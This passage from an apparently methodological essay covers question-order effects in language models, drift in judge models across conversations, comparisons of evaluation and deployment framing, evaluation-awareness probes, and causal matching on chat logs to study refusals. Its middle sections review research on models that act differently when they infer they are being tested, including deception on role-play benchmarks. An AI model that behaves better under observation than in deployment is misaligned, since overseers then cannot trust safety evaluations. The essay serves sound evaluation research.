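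The near-zero residual is also less reassuring because Fitch excluded one pair of words from the whole study for having a residual of 0.602 in this same condition. Restoring that pair barely changes the margin between framing and position, so the main result doesn't depend on the exclusion. However, the result is based on only one model, 13 pairs of project-management terms and very short documents.

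### The order of questions

Survey researchers have long known that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did so after a question about Al Gore. For Gore, the share was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

The QQ (quantum question) equality is a regularity in such data. Let $p_{AB}$ be the distribution of answers when question A comes first and $p_{BA}$ the distribution when B comes first, with the answer to A always written first. The equality states that

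$$q=\big[p_{AB}(\text{yes},\text{no})+p_{AB}(\text{no},\text{yes})\big]-\big[p_{BA}(\text{yes},\text{no})+p_{BA}(\text{no},\text{yes})\big]=0 .$$

The equality means that the two answers disagree equally often in both orders. In the Gallup poll they disagreed for 22.1% of respondents in one order and 22.5% in the other, although the individual ratings moved by up to eight points. The equality follows from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, and it holds approximately across 72 sets of human data.

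So the equality tests the form of an order effect and says nothing about whether one exists. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* proves that an ordinary mechanism can satisfy it too. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answers the second question independently. If $a$ and $b$ are the chances of a "yes" to each question when it comes first, the answers disagree with probability

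$$(1-r)\,[a(1-b)+(1-a)b]$$

in either order, so $q=0$. The second question's answers still move towards the first's.

The audit tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 satisfied the equality on 18 pairs of questions: ten from historical surveys, three with the names changed to detect memorised results, and five new ones. For each order, it recorded the model's probabilities for the first answer, then inserted each possible first answer into the conversation and recorded the probabilities for the second. Five pairs satisfied the equality to within 0.02, and the other 13 violated it.

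We can learn little from these verdicts, because the model was nearly certain of its answers. For 17 of the 18 pairs, one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. When every answer is certain, the two answers either always agree or always disagree in a given order, so $q$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. Many mechanisms produce a zero, and changing one answer then moves $q$ by 1. In one pair, asking the model to answer as a survey respondent moved $q$ from −0.01 to −1.00. In another pair, the model answered "no" to both questions in one order, but "yes" to both with probability 39% in the other. The equality held despite this large order effect because the two answers never disagreed.

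Labels made the problem worse, because the verdict for four of the 13 pairs that used letters depended on which answer the audit labelled A and which it labelled B. For one pair, $q$ was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other. Before using the equality, researchers should check that the answers vary enough for it to be informative.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Shuffling options rearranges a fixed text, but changing the order of questions also changes what the model writes in between. The earlier answers become part of the context for the later ones, which is the interference that separate contexts normally prevent. An order effect across turns therefore combines the influence of the earlier question with that of the answer it received, and the two can be hard to see in a simple swap. Suppose a model says "yes" to a question 50% of the time on its own, 60% after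 answering "yes" to another question and 30% after answering "no". If it answers "yes" to the other question 80% of the time, the overall rate is

$$0.8\times60\%+0.2\times30\%=54\%.$$

The swap shows an order effect of four points, while the earlier answer makes a difference of 30.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolates the influence of an earlier answer on a later one by writing the earlier answer for the model. Each conversation contains a question such as "Is chess a sport?", a forced "Yes" or "No", and a second question such as "Is chess physically demanding?" The two conversations in a pair differ only in the forced answer, which is a single token, so any change in the second answer comes from the first. Armstrong tested 22 open models with up to 73 billion parameters on 3,600 ordered pairs of questions covering 120 subjects. The earlier answer shifted the later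 one, and the size and direction of the shift depended on the pair of questions. Removing a single pattern of internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. However, forcing the answer may create conversations that the model would hardly ever produce by itself.

Longer histories matter for judge models because companies often put many items through one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (accumulated message effect on LLM judgments; Temkit, 2026) had 12 models approve or reject 63 items (code, online comments and meals) by answering "yes" or "no". Each item appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. These judgements were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Ten runs per condition gave about 84,000 responses. In 15.3% of the comparisons, the most common answer after a history differed from the most common answer without one. Some of these changes would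 also occur on a rerun, although repeated baseline runs agreed about 97% of the time.

The direction of the effect needs care. Temkit's score is the change in the rate of "no" after the mostly negative and mixed histories, but the change in the rate of "yes" after the mostly positive one. Converting all three to the same scale gives this:

| Earlier judgements | Temkit's score | Change in "yes" answers (points) |
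|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 |

Temkit's average score of −0.054 has no clear meaning, because it adds changes in "no" to changes in "yes". The paper interprets the score as a pull towards "no" and towards the prevailing answer in the history, but by its own formula the models said "yes" more often after every kind of history, and most of all after a run of rejections. Its other data also show this pattern. GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of approving code rose above its baseline of 13% under every history tested, and the paper's most extreme examples are comments that the model always rejected when shown alone and always approved after ten mostly negative judgements.

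Conversation history still matters after this correction. Five earlier judgements had about as much effect as 50. Replacing balanced judgements with factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, cut the shift in code reviews from 30 to 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Earlier judgements therefore seem to matter more than the length of the conversation.

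Temkit also reports that the position of biased judgements is irrelevant. Scores were between −0.36 and −0.39 whether five mostly negative turns came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, came at the end or were spread throughout. But the other 45 turns were balanced judgements, and the same two models averaged about −0.38 when all 50 were balanced. The five turns may have had no effect, in which case moving them could not have changed the scores.

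A final experiment shows how easily order and content become confounded. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with the good items first, then the borderline ones, then the bad. The rate of "no" rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the 14th position. The main text attributes this rise to the models' accumulating answers but, according to an appendix, the bad items came last and would have received more rejections anyway. When good and bad items alternated, there was no significant trend.

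Measuring drift properly requires every item to appear at every position, across different conversations. Williams squares suit this well because they also balance which item comes immediately before which, though they don't balance the influence of judgements further back. With 21 items, the usual construction takes 42 conversations. The analyst should treat each conversation as a cluster, since one unusual early answer can affect every later one. If the aim is only to get fair judgements, Temkit's simpler advice is to give each item a fresh context, which avoids the problem.

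## Comparing evaluation and deployment contexts

An analyst can check whether a safety test predicts a model's ordinary behaviour by holding the request fixed and varying the setting it appears to come from. Much of the research concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. But a model can have this ability without acting on it, and its behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

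### Benchmark prompts and user prompts

The easiest comparison is between benchmark prompts and ordinary requests. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a draft report based on 32,170 runs, includes one. It uses a collection from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that labels each prompt as an evaluation or as ordinary use. All six models tested refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points, and the difference was significant for five of them after Holm correction.

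However, the 100 evaluation prompts and 100 ordinary prompts are different requests. Benchmarks contain more multiple-choice questions, more formal wording and often more dangerous requests, and any of these could raise the refusal rate. The comparison has the same flaw as the lopsided table at the start, so Jonnalagadda claims only that the label predicts refusals, not that being tested causes them.

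Research on models' internal activity has the same problem. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a prompt, such as whether it is a test, from the numbers a model computes while processing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) it examined. The evaluation prompts came from three benchmarks and the deployment prompts from WildChat, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising a benchmark's layout.

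*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, ICLR 2026) tested this by varying context and format independently. The evaluation prompts were either standard benchmark questions or opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue understanding. The deployment prompts were real user messages, either unchanged or rewritten by another model as benchmark-style questions. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and unchanged user messages, and another on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as evaluation based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activity.

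| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User messages | User messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe labelled nearly every user message as an evaluation once the message looked like a benchmark question. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because the probe still classified almost all user messages as deployment after they were rewritten in an academic tone.

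Devbunova takes the second row as evidence that a probe can learn the context once format no longer reveals it. That conclusion is less secure, because the first line of a MuTual dialogue is ordinary conversation with no sign of a test. A probe that labels all such lines as evaluation has probably learned to recognise the dataset. A stronger test would use casual evaluation prompts from a source not used to train the probe.

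If a model's behaviour depends only on layout, its benchmark scores can still mislead, because real users seldom write in that layout. The remedy would be simpler, though, because testers could change the format of their questions without having to hide that they were testing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* repeated the crossed design with 32 open models and asked them to classify the prompts. The best model scored only 0.622, where 0.5 is chance.

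### The same request in three frames

Burnat and Davidson's protocol places each request in an evaluation, a deployment and a neutral frame, so that comparisons between frames use the same requests. The pilot has 840 runs per model, with 120 at temperature 0 and 360 each at temperatures 0.4 and 0.8. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that is never shown the frame, classifies each response as a refusal, harmful compliance, off-topic text or a continuation of the prompt as if it were a template.

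Burnat and Davidson consider three explanations for a difference between frames. The model may be sensitive to any change of wording, it may be familiar with a benchmark item from its training data, or it may respond to the cue that it is being tested. Familiarity with an item is the same in all three frames, so it can't cause a difference by itself, but it could make the model more responsive to the frame. The full study will check whether the framing effect persists for unfamiliar items and whether it is larger than the effect of paraphrasing. The pilot tests neither and uses only one wording for each frame.

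OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose by 11.8 points from the neutral to the evaluation frame (p = 0.007), but few of the extra refusals replaced harmful answers. Harmful compliance fell by 2.9 points, while template continuations fell by 8.2 points, from 45.0% to 36.8% of responses. The judge also counts this model's many empty responses as refusals. Chat models rarely continue a prompt as if it were a template in normal use, and Burnat and Davidson can't rule out that the chat format contributed to their results.

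The same model gave harmful responses in 10 of 280 runs under the evaluation frame and 20 of 280 under the deployment frame, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. Six items had fewer harmful responses under evaluation, none had more, and 14 were tied. Burnat and Davidson report p = 0.024 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each item's difference. But with only six items that differ, an exact version of the test cannot give a p-value below $2/2^6=0.031$. Their clustered regression gives p = 0.175. One item produced 29 of the model's 48 harmful responses across all frames. The reduction under evaluation is plausible, but confirming it would take many more items.

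The other instruction-tuned models showed a different pattern. These are the differences in percentage points:

| Model | Refusal, evaluation − neutral | Refusal, deployment − neutral | Refusal, evaluation − deployment | Harmful compliance, evaluation − deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +11.8 | +7.5 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | −3.6 | +11.4 | −15.0 | +12.1 |
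| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | −3.2 | +5.7 | −8.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.0 | +24.6 | −19.6 | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.2 | +3.9 | −7.1 | 0.0 |

All four models refused less often under the evaluation frame than under the deployment frame, and three of them complied harmfully more often. Compared with the neutral frame, the evaluation frame changed their refusal rates by no more than five points, and the deployment frame accounted for more than half of each gap in refusal rates. This suggests that the gaps arose mainly because the models became more cautious when told that a user had sent the request in a live interaction, rather than less cautious during tests.

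### A second judge and the sample size

Burnat and Davidson rescored every response with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta. With the first judge's labels, the evaluation frame's effect on harmful compliance differed significantly between OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and three of the other four models. With Llama-Guard's labels, only the difference from Llama-3.1-8B remained significant (p = 0.036). OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's rate of harmful responses was still 2.5 points lower under evaluation than under deployment. Burnat and Davidson conclude that the contrast between model families depends on the judge.

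The second judge doesn't refute the first, however. Llama-Guard labels responses only as safe or unsafe, so it can't check the refusal rates in the table. It also labels some refusals unsafe because they mention the dangerous topic, as in a sentence declining to make a firearm untraceable. Errors like this shrink a real difference even when they are equally common in every frame. Suppose a judge labels a share $s$ of harmful responses and a share $f$ of harmless ones as unsafe. If the true harmful rate under frame $c$ is $h_c$, the measured rate is

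$$f+(s-f)h_c ,$$

so the measured difference between two frames is $(s-f)(h_1-h_0)$. With $s=70\%$ and $f=20\%$, a true difference of 12 points appears as 6. The judges do disagree about more than this, since the first counts general explanations of topics such as lock-picking as harmful and Llama-Guard doesn't. For Llama-3.1-70B they agreed less often than chance would predict. Human labels are needed to decide which pattern is right.

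Burnat and Davidson also forecast the sample sizes that would give an 80% chance of detecting effects as large as those in the OLMo pilot:

| Comparison | Forecast sample size |
|---|---|
| Refusal, evaluation against neutral | 103 |
| Refusal, deployment against neutral | 274 |
| Harmful compliance, evaluation against deployment | 439 |
| Refusal, evaluation against deployment | 884 |

They compare these figures with the 480 items planned for the full study and conclude that it will be too small for the last comparison. But the forecast counts trials, not items, and each item supplies 14 pairs of runs for every comparison. The pilot's clustered regression allows a rough check. It gave a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.29 for the last comparison with 20 items. The z-statistic grows with the square root of the number of items, and an 80% chance of detection requires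 an expected value of about 2.8, so the study would need

$$20\times\left(\frac{2.8}{1.29}\right)^2\approx 94\text{ items.}$$

The planned 480 items should therefore be enough if the true effect is as large as the pilot estimate, but this is far from certain because that estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

### Adding a notice about the test

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* shows again why a design needs a condition without any label. It gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests and used a language model to judge whether they complied. Average compliance was 18.0% without a label, 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real and 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Since both labels had about the same effect, a more likely explanation than being tested is that models become more careful when a prompt stresses that their response matters. Supporting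 this explanation takes all three conditions, because comparing only the two labels would suggest that context hardly matters, and comparing only the grader label with no label would suggest that being tested makes models safer.

The scoring method also affected the results here. A search for typical refusal phrases put compliance between 17% and 18% in all three conditions and found a significant framing effect in one of 140 comparisons, whereas the judge model found 21.

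Wording that signals an evaluation can also contain instructions. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* that evaluation-style prompts made GPT-OSS-20B write much longer reasoning and made it less likely to return only the answer. But those prompts also asked the model to show its work, while the realistic versions asked for the answer alone, so much of the difference could come from the model following those instructions.

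Jonnalagadda tested a notice one clause at a time. The full notice said that the model was being evaluated, that safety researchers were the reviewers and that its answers would be compared with its behaviour in deployment. The clauses could have opposite effects, because a model might treat the last one as an instruction to answer as it would in deployment. In a first experiment with eight models and four types of task, the notice did not significantly change the refusal rate in any of the 32 combinations.

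A later experiment used 297 prompts from alignment tests. The full notice lowered refusals by 6.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 10.4) and raised them by 5.4 points for Qwen3-235B (1.4 to 9.4). It had no clear effect on the other four models. No single clause had a significant effect after correction, and the separate effects of the three clauses added up to roughly that of the full notice.

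These results are compatible with three small effects that add together, but the experiment was very unlikely to detect any one of them. If the clauses contributed equally, each would change refusals by about two points, while the confidence intervals for the full notice extend about four points either way. The experiment also didn't test the clauses in pairs, so it can't show whether two of them reinforce each other. Testing every combination of three clauses would take eight conditions instead of five.

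Unlike the Apollo labels, the notice was assigned by the experimenter and attached to the same requests, so the added text caused the changes in refusal. Those changes do not explain why models refuse evaluation prompts more often in the Apollo collection, where the requests themselves differ.

### Rewriting a test to look real

Adding a notice that a request is real leaves the rest of the benchmark prompt unchanged, so the request may still look artificial. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote the whole prompt instead. They began with 371 role-playing scenarios designed to tempt a model to deceive someone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each, meant to sound more natural, and the researchers used a probe to select the version that looked most like deployment. If none scored higher than the original, they kept the original. Six models then answered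 both sets of prompts, and judge models classified each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

With the rewritten prompts, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Claude Opus 4.1 gave 205 deceptive answers to the original prompts and 97 to the rewritten ones. The answers from the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly changed.

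The rewriting changed the task as well as its realism. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid the blame, and the manager asks what happened. Making an excuse fits that role. In the rewritten version, the user has missed the deadline and asks the model what to tell the manager. A model could reasonably lie in the role play and recommend honesty to the user, even if it regarded both prompts as tests. Xiong and colleagues checked by hand whether each rewrite kept the same intent, but these two versions would fail an equivalence audit that required the same answers to be acceptable for both.

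The probe's scores give another reason for doubt. The share of prompts it classified as deployment rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%, so it still classified nearly three-quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests. Xiong and colleagues included a control with randomly altered sentences, but report its effect only on probe scores, not on deception. A better design would cross task with style by writing a test-like and a realistic version of each role play and each request for advice.

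Xiong and colleagues describe benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on behaviour in deployment, but their models were more deceptive on the benchmark prompts than on the rewrites. If the rewrites do represent deployment, this benchmark overstates how deceptive the models are in deployment.

Rewriting is easier to control when the item has a correct answer. In preliminary work, Atharva rephrased mathematics questions as everyday requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could generally no longer identify them as tests. The experiment measured only whether the model recognized the questions as tests. Since the correct answer stays the same, a follow-up could compare the model's accuracy on the two versions.

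### Remarks about being tested

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the request looks like a test. If such remarks accompanied changes in behaviour, testers could use them as a convenient warning sign.

Jonnalagadda looked for a link between remarks and refusals in Qwen3-235B's responses to safety prompts. The analysis compared 63 prompts on which a remark appeared only after the evaluation notice was added with prompts on which no remark appeared in either condition. The notice raised refusals by 22.2 points more in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 42.9). In a preregistered repeat on new prompts, with 100 in the first group, the difference was −1.7 points (−17.5 to 13.9).

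Even a result that replicated would be hard to interpret, because the analysis sorts prompts by something the model wrote after receiving the notice. Suppose a model refuses every prompt half the time, with or without the notice. With the notice, 60% of its refusals contain a remark, and its other responses never do. Among responses without a remark, the refusal rate is then

$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5}=29\%.$$

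The notice appears to lower refusals from 50% to 29% on prompts without a remark and to raise them from 50% to 100% on prompts with one. The gap between the groups is 71 points, although neither the notice nor the remark affects refusals.

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, Jonnalagadda's summary of the work, opens with a more striking claim that this kind of selection also affects. It states that Claude Opus 4.7 becomes about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests when told that safety researchers will review its response. The figure comes from 65 prompts on which the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation in neither condition. A separate run on 125 safety prompts, without this selection, found no change (95% confidence interval −10.4 to 12.8). Selection can't explain the whole discrepancy, because it removed only about ten of the original 75 safety prompts. The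 later estimate of 6.7 points is a better guide, since it uses more prompts and doesn't select them by what the model wrote.

A study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which Jonnalagadda discusses, gets closer to the effect of the remark itself. It covers eight open models and four benchmarks on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions, with 500 items in each. The researchers first ran each prompt several times and compared answers from runs with and without a spontaneous remark. This holds the prompt fixed, but it measures only an association, because a run already heading towards a refusal may be more likely to produce a remark.

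They next inserted a sentence about evaluation into the reasoning and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted an unrelated reflective sentence in the same place, which separates the effect of the sentence's content from the effect of inserting any sentence. They also removed spontaneous remarks about evaluation by cutting the reasoning just before the first one and generating new text until the model finished without a remark. In the control, they cut just after the remark and generated the rest again. Removal is harder to interpret than insertion because it keeps only the continuations in which the model doesn't return to the subject.

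Spontaneous remarks were associated with only small shifts in the distribution of answers, at most 3.7 points, and sentences inserted about a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect. Timing may partly explain this. Sentences inserted at the start moved answers to political questions towards a noncommittal response by 11.3 points, which suggests that the model's answer is often fixed before a later remark appears.

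Recognising a test may strongly affect a model's behaviour even if its remarks about being tested have little effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* finds that a model's internal activity can differ between tests and deployment even when its text rarely mentions the difference. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with more harmful requests when its activity was pushed towards the "evaluation" pattern and fewer when it was pushed towards "deployment". The shifts were as large as 7.5 points, and random changes of the same size had no such effect. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly more often when researchers suppressed patterns related to evaluation awareness.

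Developers report some of this evidence in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports that the model's remarks about evaluation became more common during training and ended at a level similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, despite a different training procedure. Frequent remarks give testers a reason to look for a change in behaviour, but testers have to compare responses to find out whether there is one.

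### What a frame can reveal about deployment

Telling a model that an interaction is live does not make a test equivalent to deployment. Real deployment can include long histories, files, tools and actions with consequences, and users don't normally say that they are real. Some labels may even suggest a test. For example, one of Jonnalagadda's conditions told the model that it was in production and that no evaluation, scoring or testing was taking place. A company has little reason to tell its own chatbot this, so a model could reasonably infer that a tester wrote it.

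A model that gives a label little weight will show only a small framing effect, even if its behaviour depends heavily on whether it infers a test. Suppose it refuses a request 80% of the time when it infers a test and 40% of the time when it infers a real user. If $\pi$ is the probability that it infers a test, the refusal rate is

$$0.8\pi+0.4(1-\pi)=0.4+0.4\pi .$$

Suppose an evaluation label gives $\pi=0.9$ and a deployment label gives $\pi=0.6$, because the request still looks like a benchmark item. The refusal rates are 76% and 64%. Refusal rates therefore differ by 12 points between the labels, but by 40 points between the two inferences. A small framing effect is thus weak evidence that a benchmark predicts behaviour in deployment.

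In principle, the analyst could ask the model in a separate branch how likely it is that it is being tested, then divide the label's effect on refusals by its effect on that probability. Here that gives $12/0.3=40$ points, the full difference. This instrumental variables estimate is valid only if the model acts on the probability it states and the label affects refusals solely by changing that probability. The phrase "internal safety evaluation" probably fails the second condition, because the word "safety" may itself affect refusals.

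Published frames can become less useful over time. Burnat and Davidson warn that a developer could train a model to respond identically to a known set of frames even if it still reacts to other signs of a test. They recommend varying the wording at random and replacing it periodically.

A difference in behaviour also does not show what the model intends. OLMo-3's base version refused most often under the deployment frame, and the pattern reversed after instruction training. Burnat and Davidson suggest that the training data may have paired evaluation-like wording with refusals more often, although they have not examined those data. A model could learn this association without aiming to pass tests. Strategic behaviour explains the results for the other model families even less well, because they gave more harmful answers under the evaluation frame, which a model trying to look safe would be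 unlikely to do. Training otherwise identical models with and without the suspected examples would test the training-data explanation directly.

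## Using conversation logs when identical prompts are rare

An analyst who can still call the model can create a missing matching prompt by making one edit to a real prompt and rerunning it, as Karvonen and colleagues did. The analyst must rely on logs if the provider has retired the model, if the platform added search results to each prompt without recording them, or if the outcome is what users did next.

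Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, asks whether people abandon a conversation when a chatbot refuses their request. An experiment would have to make the model answer risky requests that it would normally refuse. Companies that use a model through a provider's interface usually can't change when it refuses, and it is too late to run an experiment on the users of 2023. But a log may contain two nearly identical requests, one refused and one answered.

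### Where repeated prompts come from

Exact repeats in public logs often come from software rather than from two people independently asking the same thing. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025, *Flipping the Dialogue*) needed natural conversations from WildChat to train a model that imitates users. They found many templates that recurred with small variations, one of which appeared in 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336.

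In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found 774 templates in a later, larger release. The ten most common account for over 15% of the conversations in that release. One sets up a playful chatbot for a gaming group, and others translate recipes or check whether a text is a job advertisement. Nine of the ten appeared in intense bursts after September 2024, which suggests programs were sending the requests.

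Accepting only exact matches would therefore over-represent automated traffic. When the text filled into a template is also identical, the analyst can treat all the copies as one matched set and weight it like any other.

### Matching near-duplicates

*Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, describes exact matching of ordinary messages as nearly impossible. The analyst has to accept near-duplicates and decide how similar they must be.

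The text used for matching must not be affected by the factor being studied. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, warn that matching on such text introduces a new bias. A study of refusals should therefore match on the user's message before the refusal, not on the whole conversation. A study of framing should first remove the framing phrase from each prompt. Otherwise, two copies of the same request would look less similar just because they were framed differently.

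The analyst then compares the texts' embeddings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Moderate values mean little, because Kireyev's examples of unrelated prompts have similarities between 0.28 and 0.39. The caliper sets the lowest similarity that the analyst will accept.

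The analyst then pairs each prompt in one condition with the most similar prompt in the other, if the two fall within the caliper, and drops prompts that have no match. Reusing prompts across pairs gives closer matches, but the pairs are no longer independent.

The analyst can also form larger groups and give each its own intercept. This uses more of the data, but a group can include prompts that are not very similar to each other. If prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.85, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C could be as low as 0.445. To prevent this, the analyst can require every pair of prompts in a group to be within the caliper.

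After matching, the analyst checks balance, which is how similar the prompts in each condition are on average in features such as length, language, date and estimated risk. The usual measure for each feature is the difference in means between conditions divided by the feature's standard deviation.

To check overlap, the analyst can fit a model that predicts the condition from the prompt. The predicted probability is called the propensity score. If it is 98% for many prompts, the other condition has few similar prompts to compare them with. Matching on the score alone is less useful. Roberts and colleagues, who study censorship in China, point out that it could pair a post about a protest with a pornographic one because censors are equally likely to remove both.

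The analyst then estimates the effect from the within-set differences, clusters the standard errors by user, and repeats the analysis with stricter and looser calipers.

### The bias that a caliper leaves

Near-duplicate prompts still differ in content, which biases the estimate by $c\,\bar\delta$ even with an intercept for each matched set. Here the content slope $c$ is the rise in the outcome per unit of some aspect of content, such as how risky the request is on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\bar\delta$ is the average signed difference in that aspect within pairs. With a slope of 0.5 and an average difference of 0.04, the bias is 0.02, or two percentage points. Differences in opposite directions cancel, but bias remains when the prompts in one condition tend to be riskier than their partners.

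A stricter caliper should shrink the gap but leaves fewer pairs. If 20% of the pairs are discordant and the effect is small, the standard error with $n$ pairs is about $\sqrt{0.2/n}$, which is 1.0 percentage point for 2,000 loosely matched pairs and 5.8 percentage points for 60 closely matched pairs.

If the loose pairs have a bias of two points and the tight pairs have none, the typical total error is $\sqrt{1.0^2+2.0^2}=2.2$ points for the loose pairs and 5.8 for the tight ones. The loose estimate is usually closer to the truth, but its 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 48% of the time, because the interval accounts for noise but not bias. With 20,000 loose pairs, the interval would almost never contain the true effect. About 400 tight pairs would be as accurate as the 2,000 loose ones, and their interval would contain the true effect about 95% of the time.

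Group intercepts don't remove bias from differences between requests within a group. Suppose a group contains requests for violent stories, and the model tends to refuse the more graphic ones. The intercept accounts for the group's average level of violence, but the regression still compares more graphic refused requests with milder answered ones. Adding a measure of violence to the regression removes this bias to the extent that the measure is accurate and the regression correctly models its relationship to the outcome.

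Text may also be a poor substitute for what the analyst wants to hold constant. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) considers patients whose records contain text related to an unrecorded trait. Matching on a propensity score estimated from the text generally gives biased estimates unless that score can be converted into the true probability of treatment.

### Reading the matched pairs

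Different methods find very different matches in the same collection. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) combined 26 ways of representing text with five measures of distance, and used each of the 130 combinations to match articles from Fox News with articles from CNN about the same story. Thirteen combinations found no pairs, and the rest found between 41 and 1,605. Of the 30,647 distinct pairs, 77% were each found by only one combination.

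The researchers then asked people to rate 505 pairs of articles from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (the same event). In earlier pilot surveys, average ratings from two groups of people correlated at 0.85, so readers broadly agreed on what makes a good match. Mozer and colleagues report a trade-off between the number and the quality of matches, although many methods maximized neither. For nearly exact matches, they recommend representations that keep as much of the wording as possible, because matching on topics may pair texts that share only a topic.

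Reading matched pairs can reveal problems that don't show up in averages. Roberts and colleagues advise checking whether the representation has lost an important distinction, such as that between a political protest and a holiday parade, and whether the caliper is too permissive. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) describes a study in which reading the narratives of a few closely matched pairs suggested a missing confounder, a person's interest in playing sports. The researchers searched all the narratives for related keywords, added two variables and matched again. The estimate rose slightly, but the confidence intervals and p-values were similar.

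Roberts and colleagues used matching to find what they call censorship mistakes, in which censors removed one of two similar posts by different Chinese social media users and left the other. Users who had been censored were more likely to be censored again, but they didn't write fewer posts. This comparison is credible only if the censors' choice of which post to remove had nothing to do with differences between the users.

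### Refusals that depend on sampling

Language models sometimes respond differently to the same prompt, and this inconsistency is easier to defend as random. In the logs of GPT-4-Turbo's November 2023 version, Kireyev found ten conversations with the same request for an episode based on the film *Encanto*. The model refused in nine and complied in one. If the prompt, model and settings are the same, random sampling determines which conversations get a refusal.

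The treatment in RAW is therefore the model's refusal, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message after the model's first response. Kireyev estimates the average effect of refusal on the conversations that the model refused. The data cover 15 models and 354,127 conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected from a public demonstration site. They form 19 cells, each consisting of one model in one pool of conversations. Some WildChat pools represent general traffic, and others oversample risky prompts.

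A judge model labels each response as a refusal or not. The analysis covers only prompts with a moderation score (an automatic estimate of harmfulness) above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there. Kireyev applies four estimators:

- Score matching pairs conversations whose moderation scores differ by at most 0.1.
- Close matching also requires similar embeddings.
- Doubly robust weighting uses every conversation and adjusts for both the embedding and the score.
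- Trimmed weighting does the same after dropping prompts with a predicted refusal probability below 10% or above 90%.

Score matching can pair unrelated prompts. For example, it paired the refused request "Write a python code to destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve. Close matching avoids such pairs but loses most of the data. Vicuna-13b's risky pool, with 2,207 conversations and 537 refusals, yielded only 61 close pairs, even at a lenient minimum similarity of 0.7. Even at a similarity of 0.90, one pair matches a request for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours with a request for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house.

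### Doubly robust weighting

An invented example shows how weighting works. Suppose a log contains 100 refused and 100 answered conversations:

| | Mild prompts | Risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused conversations | 20 | 80 |
| Answered conversations | 80 | 20 |
| Users who continue after a refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Users who continue after an answer | 50% | 20% |

A refusal lowers continuation by ten percentage points for both kinds of prompt. But across both kinds together, 16% of users continue after a refusal and 44% after an answer, a raw gap of −28 points. The raw gap is larger because most of the refusals were to prompts whose users seldom continue anyway.

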